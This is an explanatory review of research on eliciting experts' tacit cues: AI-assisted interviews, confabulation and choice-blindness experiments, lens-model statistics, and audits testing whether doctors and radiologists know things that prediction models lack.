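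Twelve professional designers did one task with the assistant and another using ordinary think-aloud. With the assistant, 83.2% of their decisions had what the researchers call a strong explanation, compared with 13.9% without it. The designers didn't find the work more mentally demanding with the assistant. They accepted 85% of the reasons it suggested, either unchanged or after revision.

The assistant made the explanations fuller, but not necessarily more accurate. The researchers counted an explanation as strong if it referred to something in the situation, to prior knowledge or a rule of thumb, or to a comparison with alternatives. A designer who moved a button because it looked wrong would have given a weak explanation, even if that was the whole reason. Designers may also accept a suggested reason because it sounds sensible, not because they had it in mind. An engineer could test the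 reasons by changing the feature a designer mentioned and checking whether the designer then chose differently.

This remedy also depends on the expert being able to pause and answer a question, which a designer can do but a fire officer can't. For emergency work, the nearest substitute is to film the job and ask about it immediately afterwards, much as Sullivan's team did with the surgeons.

### Interviews run or coded by AI

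Language models could make interviews much cheaper, so it would be practical to question more experts. *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Johnson, 2025) describes a test by Van den Bent and colleagues (2025) in which either an AI system or a person interviewed experts about transport tasks. The AI interviews took 10 minutes and the human ones took 35. The researchers turned the results into ontologies, which are structured lists of the concepts in a field and their relationships. The ontologies from the AI interviews lacked about 20% to 30% of the concepts in those from the human interviews.

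An AI interviewer that finds 70% to 80% of the concepts in less than a third of the time may still be worth using. A team could use the time saved to interview two more experts, who might supply what the first left out. The human interviews are also the standard in this comparison, so it can't reveal anything that both kinds of interview missed.

More seriously, Johnson reports that on average, 19% to 32% of the content in the AI-generated results was not something the expert had mentioned. Some of these additions might be correct and useful in a training manual, but they defeat the purpose of an interview meant to find cues nobody has written down, because a language model is likely to fill gaps with what it learned from written sources. An AI interviewer that added the textbook signs of sepsis to a nurse's account in 1990 would have made the list longer without finding "sick eyes". A team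 can guard against this by deleting any item that can't be matched to a passage in the transcript. The test is at least a year old, and newer models may invent less and ask better follow-up questions.

There is less evidence about using AI to code transcripts. Johnson cites a program by Du and colleagues (2019) that reached about 47% accuracy in detecting relevant phrases and 74% in identifying the relations between them. That program predates today's language models, so its results are weak evidence of how well they would do. Researchers could test a current model by giving it the same transcripts as two human coders and using the kappa statistic from Militello's study of nurses to measure whether it agrees with each coder as well as the coders agree with each other.

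A language model could also list the cues already in textbooks and manuals before an interview, so that the interviewer can spend the time asking what else the expert notices. None of these studies tested this. A fair trial would give half the interviewers such a list, then count the cues each group found that were missing from the textbooks and useful for predicting outcomes in new cases.

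## Experiments on whether people can report what moved their judgment

An expert may list every cue in a situation and still be wrong about which one mattered. People sometimes give a sincere but false account of why they judged or acted as they did, which psychologists call confabulation. An interviewer usually can't detect this, but experimenters can by giving a cue to some people and not others, measuring how much it changes their judgments, and then asking what influenced them.

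### Explaining a choice with a plausible theory

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had 81 students memorise word pairs and then do a second task, such as naming a detergent. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide. The researchers tested eight such cues, which raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10% to 20% on average.

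The researchers then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked directly whether the pairs had affected them, about a third of the students said they probably had. But these reports were slightly negatively correlated with the real effects. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for one word 2.44 times as many students reported an influence as the pair had probably influenced.

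The students left out one cause, the word pair, but the causes they did name, such as a student's mother, may still have played a part. About half of the students who gave the expected word would have given it without the pair, and for the others, the pair may have worked only because they already knew the brand. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their cues may often have been necessary for a response without being sufficient.

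In another study, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of the 52 shoppers mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, virtually all denied that it had affected their choice.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people answer questions about what influenced them by judging which causes are plausible, not by remembering what went on in their minds. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea by having women read a job applicant's file and rate her on four qualities. The researchers varied five facts about the applicant, such as whether she had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Afterwards, the women said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such facts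 would affect their own ratings.

| Quality rated | Correlation between women's reports and real effects | Correlation between women's reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The women correctly reported what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers also guessed correctly, and their guesses correlated 0.98 with the real effects. It is common knowledge that good grades suggest intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

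Each correlation is based on only five facts, so the low ones are imprecise. The correlations also use group averages, which could hide a few women who knew exactly what had swayed them. The experiments can't show how often people are wrong in general, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong.

### What people can report while they work

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply that people's ability to report what moved their judgment depends on what they are asked and when. In their model, people can report information that they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem puts this information into words. If a researcher asks later, the person has to retrieve it from long-term memory, which is less reliable. If the person never attended to the information, there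 is nothing to retrieve, and they can only infer an answer.

They argue that many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed led participants to infer their answers rather than remember them. In one study, researchers asked participants why they had taken more electric shock than average. Participants couldn't answer from memory, because they hadn't compared themselves with the average while taking the shocks. In other studies, researchers asked what people would have done in different circumstances, which also can't be remembered. Researchers also often asked their questions after the relevant information had probably left short-term memory.

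Reports made during a task agree much better with behaviour. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment by Dulany and O'Connell in which people sorted cards and stated the rule they were following. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would. However, announcing a choice is easier than naming the cue behind it. The participants were also consciously trying out rules, whereas an experienced nurse looking at an infant may not be.

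Ericsson and Simon concede that people generally can't report the intermediate steps of immediate recognition, and that they report a process less fully once practice has made it automatic. Dean and Martin used word pairs to demonstrate the effect of practice. Participants learned to connect A with B and B with C, and then A with C. Most reported using B as a link at least once, but those who practised for ten extra trials reported such links significantly less often. Experienced fire officers have had far more practice than that, so Ericsson and Simon's model also predicts the trouble Klein and MacGregor had in eliciting cues for decisions made by recognition.

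Pressing experts to explain a judgment can lead them to give an inaccurate explanation. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who played a wheel of fortune on which patterns signalled whether he would win. He learned to anticipate the result but said he didn't know how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave a description that didn't match the patterns. His first answer was accurate, so an interviewer does better to accept "I don't know" than to insist on a reason.

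*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection by arguing that sceptical readings of the stocking study confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, a shopper might know that she compared the stockings and picked one, even if she doesn't know that position affected her choice. That may be right, but it would not help an engineer much, because the engineer wants to know the cause.

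### A memory of one incident

The critical decision method falls between the two kinds of report. Its questions, like those that Ericsson and Simon recommend, are about one specific episode instead of how the expert usually works. But the interview takes place months or years later, when the expert has to rely on long-term memory and has had time to develop a theory about what happened.

Its probes also differ in how much they rely on memory. An officer can try to remember what he saw when he reached the top of the stairs, but he has to reason about what would have happened without the evacuation or what a novice would have done, because neither happened. He could answer a question about which rule he was following either from memory or by reasoning. An analyst could mark each cue as remembered or inferred, just as the early fire studies marked where each piece of information came from.

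### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant why they had chosen it.

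Participants noticed the swap immediately in 13% of 354 trials, and in at most 26% when trials where they later said they had noticed something are included. Participants with unlimited time noticed more often than those given two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed but were afraid to say so.

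Some participants justified their choice with a feature that only the wrong face had, as if a man who had picked a blonde woman said he liked her dark hair. Others mentioned a feature of the face they had chosen, such as a smile, while looking at a solemn face. Raters who didn't know which trials involved a swap found the explanations equally confident, detailed and emotional whether or not the faces had been swapped. An interviewer therefore can't rely on a confident tone or vivid detail to tell a true reason from an invented one.

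However, the experiment doesn't show that people also invent their reasons when nobody has swapped the photographs. Participants were looking at the wrong face when they answered, and may have described what they liked about it. Their preference may even have changed, in which case they gave honest reasons for a new choice.

The effect also occurs with opinions that people might be expected to know well. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey of moral principles and current controversies, and secretly reversed two of their answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. They often argued coherently for the opposite of the view they had stated moments before.

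A different kind of interview seems to help people detect swaps. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 students, swapping three of each student's choices. For one of the three, the interviewer returned the photograph face down and spent at least 17 minutes taking the student back through the choice, asking what they had looked at first and what happened next, but never asking why. Students detected 80% of the swaps after this interview (20 of 25) and 33% without it (16 of 48).

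The 80% includes students who identified the swap only at the end of the experiment, in some cases after the researchers had revealed the trick. Students noticed 8 of the 25 swaps (32%) immediately when they turned the photograph over, compared with 10% in the ordinary trials. The interviewer also knew which photographs had been swapped. The questions were not the only difference between the two conditions, because students in the ordinary trials were looking at the wrong face while they explained their choice. Keeping the photograph face down might by itself have helped students notice the swap.

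A student who detects the swap remembers which face they chose, but could still be wrong about why they preferred it. The experiment therefore supports the critical decision method's practice of going back through one episode several times mainly as a way to recover what the person saw. It also tested a memory less than an hour old.

### From students and shoppers to working experts

These detection rates are a poor guide to judgments on a hospital ward. Choosing between strangers' faces takes a few seconds and has no consequences, while a nurse who called a doctor to one infant is unlikely to believe later that she called him to another. She could still be wrong about what made her call. The stocking study is closer to her situation in this respect, because the shoppers knew which pair they had chosen but not what had influenced them.

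In studies that Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed in 1971, clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from test scores and stockbrokers judged shares from financial indicators. Researchers compared the weight each expert claimed to give a score or indicator with the weight that best fitted the expert's judgments. Slovic and Lichtenstein found serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost all the studies found at least some agreement, which they had rarely seen elsewhere.

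They suggest that these experts were repeating what their training had taught them about which indicators matter. If so, experts report textbook cues most accurately, and a model builder can get those from the textbook. This can't fully explain the reports of the neonatal nurses, who named signs such as "sick eyes" that were not yet in the textbooks. But nurses on a ward also teach one another, so a sign can belong to a shared theory without appearing in the literature.

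Newer research has found people's reports to be more accurate than earlier work suggested. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked members of the American public to make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size and the quality of its kitchen. Afterwards, participants said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these weights with those that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

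The researchers also ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. Observers saw another person's choices and earned a bonus for correctly inferring that person's weights. The people who made the choices were still more accurate, with average correlations 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. They apparently knew something about their choices that observers couldn't infer.

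As a test of whether people can report tacit cues, though, this task was unusually easy. Participants saw every attribute labelled and knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose. About half of those choosing homes used only one attribute, although the results held when these participants were excluded. An expert who has to discover and name an unlabelled sign faces a much harder problem. The study is therefore better evidence that experts can say which columns of a patient's chart they rely on than that they can name tacit cues.

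Participants' accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured predicted it, including how much insight people thought they had. Interviewers may therefore gain nothing by selecting the experts who seem most self-aware.

### Reported, used and predictive cues

A cue that an expert reports can fail a model builder in three different ways, and each requires a different test.

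| Failure | Example | Effect on a model | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert reports a cue but didn't use it | Students blamed a noise for ratings that it hadn't changed | Engineers may pay for a useless sensor | Change the cue and see whether the judgment changes |
| The expert used a cue but doesn't report it | Shoppers didn't know that position affected their choice | The model may lack the cue | Vary cues that the expert didn't mention |
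| The expert used a cue that doesn't predict the outcome | Position revealed nothing about identical stockings | A model trained to imitate the expert copies the mistake | Compare the cue with outcomes |

Nisbett and Wilson had someone run a power saw in the hall while students watched a film. Students who heard the saw rated the film no lower than students who watched without the noise, yet 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts this kind of mistake because noise is a plausible reason for disliking a film.

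These failures can overlap, as with the position of the stockings, which was both unreported and useless. A cue the expert never used, like the vertical flames at the tanker fire, may still be worth keeping unless the aim is to imitate the expert.

Experts can also believe that a cue predicts something when it doesn't, an error known as illusory correlation. Nisbett and Wilson cite Chapman and Chapman's research on erroneous beliefs in psychological diagnosis, which found that people can perceive a relationship where none exists if they have a theory that leads them to expect one. People can also miss a strong relationship if they have no such theory.

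Suppose a clinician believes that suspicious patients give short answers. Of 100 patients, 40 are suspicious, and 16 of these give short answers. So do 24 of the other 60. The rate is 40% in both groups, so short answers don't help the clinician identify suspicious patients, but the clinician can honestly recall 16 patients who fit the belief. Asking for more examples would only make the belief look better supported.

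An expert's cue deserves trust only if it has a reasonably stable relationship with the outcome and the expert has had enough feedback to learn that relationship, preferably soon after each judgment. Chick sexers met both conditions, but a pilot who turns back because of the clouds never learns whether the route ahead was safe. Years of service don't guarantee good feedback, and Klein and MacGregor warn that experience and rank are less closely related to performance than one would like.

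Feedback has a drawback for interviewers, because an expert who knows how an incident ended can use the ending to explain it. The captain whose floor collapsed may have done this. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped over time, as people forget what was present and fill the gaps with what their theories suggest.

### Checks for an interviewer

The simplest precaution is to ask the expert, as soon after the event as possible, what they saw, heard and did, and only then to ask for reasons. The interviewer should also accept that the expert may not know the answer.

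To adapt Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers, an interviewer can give colleagues a short summary of the incident, without the expert's explanation, and ask which cues probably mattered. If their list matches the expert's, the interview may have recovered only what everyone in the job believes. Cues that appear only on the expert's list are more interesting, although some may be personal theories. Nisbett and Wilson also suggest asking experts beforehand which indicators they expect to rely on, to see whether their later reports are any more accurate.

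To measure the effect of hindsight, a researcher could give two groups of officers the same account of a fire, but tell one group that the floor collapsed and the other that it held. If the first group rates the quiet as much more important than the second group does, knowing the ending has influenced what officers count as a cue. A real expert's account might contain the same bias.

A false cue can test whether experts give credit to anything plausible. The psychologist Norman Maier used one in a 1931 puzzle that required people to tie together two cords hanging too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. Most people needed a hint, which Maier gave by casually setting a cord in motion. Fewer than a third of them later mentioned the hint. Some had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which didn't help anyone solve the puzzle, but all of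 them said that the twirling had helped and the real hint had not. A training scenario could similarly include a striking sign that is irrelevant to the diagnosis. If experts later called it important, their reports would need checking.

When interviewers retell an expert's story so the expert can correct it, they could also deliberately change one minor detail, provided the expert has agreed to such tests beforehand. If the expert doesn't notice that the smoke has changed from brown to grey, other details of the account may be just as uncertain. The interviewer has to restore the correct detail immediately, or the expert may remember the false one.

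*Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025) points out that when people's reports improve after training or coaching, they may have become better at guessing how their minds work without gaining any more access to them. To check for this, it suggests training attention with something unrelated to the task, such as mindfulness meditation, which gives people few new facts from which to infer the answer. If an interviewer coaches nurses by discussing the signs of sepsis, the interviewer can't tell why their reports improved, because the coaching also gives them a theory about which signs should affect their judgment.

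The strongest check is to change the cue. A researcher could prepare two versions of each patient's case, identical except that the infant's skin is grey in one and pink in the other, and assign the versions to nurses at random. The effect of the cue is then

effect = P(nurse calls a doctor | grey skin) − P(nurse calls a doctor | pink skin)

If nurses call a doctor in 70% of the grey cases and 40% of the pink ones, grey skin raises the probability of a call by 30 percentage points, whatever the nurses say about it. With enough cases per nurse, the researcher can estimate the effect for each one and compare it with her report. A nurse who never mentions colour but calls much more often when the skin is grey is using a cue she doesn't report. If another insists that colour matters but calls equally often in both versions, she is probably describing a theory of how such judgments are made rather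 than what influenced hers.

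## Statistical tests of whether experts know something a model does not

Statistical tests on past cases can show that experts have information a model lacks, even when nobody can say what it is. In contrast, a researcher who measures a cue's effect by changing it has to think of the cue first. The tests compare experts' judgments with the model's predictions and with what happened afterwards. Comparing only the accuracy of the experts and the model isn't enough, because even a less accurate expert can add information.

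### The broken leg

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example of a fact that should override a formula. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to estimate a 90% probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg, no sensible person would still rely on the formula. Broken legs are so rare that the data used to build the formula may not include any, but this one is enough to predict that he won't go.

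The implications of a broken leg are obvious, but a nurse's unease about an infant may or may not be a good reason to overrule a model. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 predictions right, and an expert overrules it in 20 cases and is right in 4 of them. This corrects 4 errors but introduces 16, raising the total from 10 to 22, so letting the expert overrule the model would be a mistake. But the model was wrong in 20% of the cases the expert doubted and only 7.5% of the others, so the doubts contain information that could improve the model.

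Meehl's book also reviewed studies in which formulas predicted better than clinicians. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 review by Dawes, found no study in which experts beat statistical prediction when both used the same inputs. That condition excludes broken-leg cases, in which the expert knows a fact that the formula lacks.

Extra information doesn't guarantee better predictions, though. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) discusses Dawes's example of a University of Oregon admissions committee that had more information than the formula used but predicted worse. The committee's ratings of psychology graduate students had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings, while the formula, which used test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college, reached 0.38. But only 23 of the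 111 students had comparable committee ratings, and the sample included nobody the committee had rejected.

### Models that beat the experts they copy

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, compared experts with models of their judgments. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear model (a weighted sum of the scores) to predict the ratings. He then compared both the psychologists' ratings and the models' predictions with the patients' diagnoses. For 86% of the psychologists, the model was more accurate than the psychologist's own ratings. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists.

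Goldberg built these models from the psychologists' ratings without using the diagnoses, so everything in them came from the psychologists. Their advantage was that a model always gives the same rating to the same scores, while a tired or distracted psychologist may not. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removed much of this inconsistency, and the average (0.35) did slightly better than a model of it (0.33).

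Dawes and a colleague then asked whether the models had learned anything subtle from the experts. They built models with random weights, requiring only that each input counted in the right direction, and models with equal weights. The table gives the correlations between predictions and outcomes in five studies.

| What people predicted | People | Models of those people | Random weights | Equal weights |
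|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, predicted by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, predicted by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as weights copied from people, and equal weights did better. The people apparently knew which inputs mattered and in which direction, but not exactly how much each one mattered. Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it.

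He illustrates this with a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors coded several features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. Their overall ratings were almost uncorrelated with how long the patients survived, but a statistical model that used the coded features did predict survival. A researcher who tested only the overall ratings would have missed the predictive information in the features the doctors coded.

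This is encouraging for eliciting cues, because experts may notice useful signs even if their final judgments are poor. But a model trained to copy an expert's judgments won't recover a cue that is missing from its inputs. Goldberg's models used only the 11 questionnaire scores, so they would have left out anything else a psychologist noticed.

### Splitting an expert's accuracy into two parts

The lens model equation explains how an expert can have information that a linear model omits and still be less accurate than a model of their own judgments. The equation comes from the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who compared judgment to looking at the world through a lens made of imperfect cues. In an early application described by the Brunswik Society (2025), 10 clinical psychologists judged the IQs of 78 patients from four factors in the patients' responses to an inkblot test. The psychologists'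 judgments had a median correlation of 0.47 with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test.

The equation splits a correlation of this kind into two parts:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

All five terms are correlations. The last column gives values for an imaginary expert.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r | How closely the expert's judgments match the outcomes | 0.684 |
| Re | How closely the best linear model of the outcomes matches them, using the recorded inputs | 0.8 |
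| Rs | How closely a linear model of the expert, using the same inputs, matches the expert's judgments | 0.8 |
| G | How closely the predictions of these two models match each other | 0.9 |
| C | How closely the errors of the two models match, that is, whether the expert's judgment is unexpectedly high when the outcome is | 0.3 |

With these values, both square roots equal 0.6, so

r = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.576 + 0.108 = 0.684

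The first part, 0.576, is accuracy that the linear models can account for. The other 0.108 comes from something they omit.

Goldberg shows that the accuracy of a model of the expert is G × Re, which is 0.72 here. The model therefore beats the expert, even though it lacks whatever produced the 0.108. It also lacks the expert's inconsistency, which in this example lowered accuracy by more than the extra information raised it. The expert would beat the model only if C were above 0.4.

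The best linear model of the outcomes is the most accurate of the three predictors, with a correlation of 0.80. The expert is the least accurate, but adding the expert's judgment to the model as another input would still raise the correlation to 0.82, because the judgment explains 9% (C²) of the variation that the model leaves unexplained.

C can reflect unrecorded cues, but it can also reflect combinations of recorded inputs that a linear model can't represent. For example, a nurse may worry about a swollen abdomen only when the infant is also pausing in breathing. If the model just adds up the two signs, her judgment will predict illness better than the model implies, although both signs are on the chart. In Goldberg's study, C was 0.08 for the typical psychologist. This can't have come from a cue missing from the data, because the psychologists saw only the scores that the models used.

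Even the scale of the inputs can change the result. Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt from five financial ratios, and 77% of the officers did better than linear models of themselves. Many of the ratios had very skewed distributions. When Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the models, 72% of the models did better than the officers they were based on, so much of the officers' apparent insight had come from a fault in the original models.

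A low C doesn't prove that experts lack extra information either, because random errors in their judgments lower C. When Goldberg averaged the 29 psychologists' ratings, C rose from 0.08 to 0.13. A hospital that finds no added information in one nurse's ratings could therefore average several nurses' ratings of the same infants before concluding that the nurses have none.

### Managers and their databases

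In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) tested whether adding an expert's judgment to a model improves forecasts. They studied five business forecasting situations and developed a way to isolate the managers' intuition. In all five, a combination of manager and model beat either one alone. On average, the combination explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two, an improvement of 16%. They made these comparisons on cases they had not used to fit the combinations, so overfitting alone doesn't explain the gain.

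The paper's subtitle recommends "50% Model + 50% Manager". A company with too few past forecasts to estimate the best weights could start with this split. Dawes's equal weights, which also needed no fitting, did well.

These managers may have added more to their models' predictions than Goldberg's psychologists did because they weren't confined to the models' inputs. A manager might know that a competitor is about to close a shop. But the database models were simple, so the managers may have helped partly by allowing for patterns in the recorded data that a better model would have captured. To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases with identical recorded data.

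### Swapping decisions between matched patients

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test that uses such cases and applied it to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to hospitalise patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, estimates the risk from nine inputs, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. They tested whether the doctors' decisions contained information about the patients that these inputs did not.

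The researchers first pair patients whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible, and count how many of the doctors' decisions were wrong. For each pair, a computer then swaps the two patients' decisions with probability one half, leaving their outcomes unchanged. The researchers count the errors again, and repeat the swapping and counting 1,000 times.

If the doctors know nothing useful beyond the nine inputs, chance determines which patient in a pair received which decision, and swapping the decisions should reduce errors as often as it increases them. If the real decisions produce fewer errors than almost all the shuffled ones, the doctors were probably responding to something outside those inputs. The share of shuffled versions that do at least as well as the real decisions is approximately the p-value, the probability of such a good result by luck.

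The data covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals. The researchers counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was sent home and then readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome, but the doctors hospitalised 86%.

The doctors were right about 55% of patients, while a rule of hospitalising everyone with a score above 7 was right about 79%. However, that rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who had a bad outcome, and the doctors sent home about 1%. A more cautious rule, hospitalising everyone with a score above 1, would have sent home 2% of the patients with bad outcomes and 33% of those who did not need to stay, compared with the doctors' 24%. Alur and colleagues call the score arguably more accurate than the doctors.

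The matched pairs nevertheless gave strong evidence that the doctors knew something extra. In 956 of 1,000 identical pairs, swapping made no difference to the number of errors, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In 42 of the other 44, the doctors had hospitalised the patient who went on to have a bad outcome and sent the other home, and in 2 they had done the reverse. If the doctors had no extra information, this would be like getting at least 42 heads in 44 coin tosses, which has a probability of less than one in a billion.

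The result applies to any model that uses only these nine inputs, because no model can give different predictions for identical inputs. The extra information the doctors used may still have been in the hospital's records. The score converts measurements such as haemoglobin into a few broad bands, so patients who matched may have had different laboratory results, which the doctors could see. Alur and colleagues found similar results with other definitions of the inputs, but a model given the full record might still use some of what the doctors knew.

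The decisions may also have influenced the outcomes. A patient in hospital is more likely to receive an urgent procedure than an identical patient at home, and the procedure counts as a bad outcome, so the doctor who admitted the patient appears to have been right. The researchers point out that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on such procedures, and that they counted readmissions. These two facts reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a patient whose bleeding stops at home might have had a procedure if admitted.

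The test also doesn't show what the doctors noticed. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners as one possibility. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't include them. A hospital may have no record of them for a patient it has rarely seen, but the doctor can ask the patient.

### Groups that a model cannot divide

Identical cases are rare when the inputs are detailed, and no two X-rays are the same. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore replace identical cases with groups that look alike to a chosen class of models. A group S qualifies if, for every model f in the class,

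|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

X and Y are again the inputs and the outcome, and α is a small number. Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The condition means that within the group, each model's predictions are at most weakly related to the outcome. If an expert's judgments are clearly related to the outcome there, they contain information that these models don't capture.

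The researchers prove that using the expert's judgments within such a group reduces the average squared error by at least 4 times the square of the judgments' covariance with the outcome, apart from a small allowance for α. If the covariance is 0.1, for example, the error falls by at least 0.04 compared with any model in the class. That would be a useful gain in a group where half the patients are ill, since predicting 50% for everyone gives an error of 0.25.

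They applied the method to diagnoses of collapsed lungs in 500 chest X-rays, made by three radiologists and eight leading algorithms. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But in 148 of the images (29.6%), all eight algorithms reported a collapse, and the radiologists could partly tell which of these patients did not have one. The percentages in the paper imply that 106 of the 148 had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The first radiologist cleared 18 of the 42 but also missed 17 of the 106.

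The radiologist therefore made 41 errors in this group and each algorithm made 42. Replacing the algorithms with the radiologist would hardly change the number of errors, but it would change which patients were harmed. The radiologist's opinion is more useful as an additional input, because it separates patients whom the algorithms treat alike.

These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so whatever helped them was in the image. The algorithms had the same data but didn't make full use of it, and better training might fix that without a new sensor. However, the researchers took the majority opinion of five other radiologists as the truth, so if radiologists share a mistaken belief about a shadow, the test counts it as expertise.

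In another task, people guessed from photographs whether groups had solved an escape-room puzzle. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a model that used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The participants' guesses still helped to predict success among groups that the model treated alike. The 33 features may have left out information that the participants used.

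Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, returned to the patients with bleeding and divided them into seven groups that no decision tree with at most three questions per patient could usefully split. The doctors' decisions still helped to predict outcomes within groups. But using the decisions in every group reduced the average squared error on new patients only from 0.144 to 0.136, which could easily be due to chance.

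The doctors' judgment added most in one of the seven groups. A hospital could leave decisions to doctors only in that group and automate the other 86%. Among patients who had no bad outcome, this would have cut the share hospitalised from 77.0% to 53.6%. But it would have caught only 97.4% of bad outcomes, below the 99% that clinical guidelines expect, so Alur and colleagues warn that it may be unsuitable for real use.

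The finding also depends on the class of models. A larger model may easily split a group that decision trees with three questions cannot, so a hospital should repeat the test with the best model it could realistically use before paying for interviews.

### Asking only for what the model lacks

If experts know something a model doesn't, the usual approach is to ask them for a forecast and combine it with the model's. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) proposes instead asking them how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information that they have and it doesn't use.

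Suppose an algorithm predicts from the records that an operation will take 120 minutes, and the surgeon knows that the patient has unusual scarring. If asked for a full forecast, the surgeon has to weigh the patient's age, the type of operation and the scarring together, and will probably weigh them a little differently each time. If asked how much to adjust the algorithm's prediction, the surgeon only has to say that the scarring will add about 20 minutes. A statistician can correct for a surgeon who always gives age too much weight, but not for one whose weighting varies unpredictably. Ibrahim and colleagues prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that this random variation makes the adjustment more useful than the full forecast.

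Asking experts for information the algorithm lacks assumes that they know what it has already taken into account. A surgeon who doesn't realise that scarring is in the records will count it twice. With many tacit cues, experts are unsure what is influencing them, so they may be unable to separate their extra information from what the algorithm already has. They could still give an overall judgment, and a researcher could separate out the extra information afterwards.

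There are many other ways to combine expert judgment with a model's output. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) compared several and found that the benefit of human judgment depended on the method. A company that sees no improvement from its managers' judgments may therefore have combined them with the model poorly.

### Experts who change the outcome

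Alur and colleagues' tests assume that experts only predict outcomes, but many experts try to change them. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) examines college advisers who work alongside an algorithm. Suppose an adviser calls some students, and those students do better than others with the same records. She may have sensed who would benefit from a call, but it's also possible that calls help everyone equally, or that she called students who would have done well anyway. The paper proves that, in general, researchers can't tell from data on actions and results whether experts are using private information to choose whom to help. The researchers therefore also read the advisers' written logs of their contact with students to learn whether and how they used information that the algorithm lacked.

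*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) provides a framework and software for calculating how much information people and AI systems can add to each other's decisions. *ComplLLM* (2026) trains language models to find signals that complement an existing prediction. In its medical application, the researchers went through four patient cases with a cardiologist and an internist to see whether the signals made sense to them.

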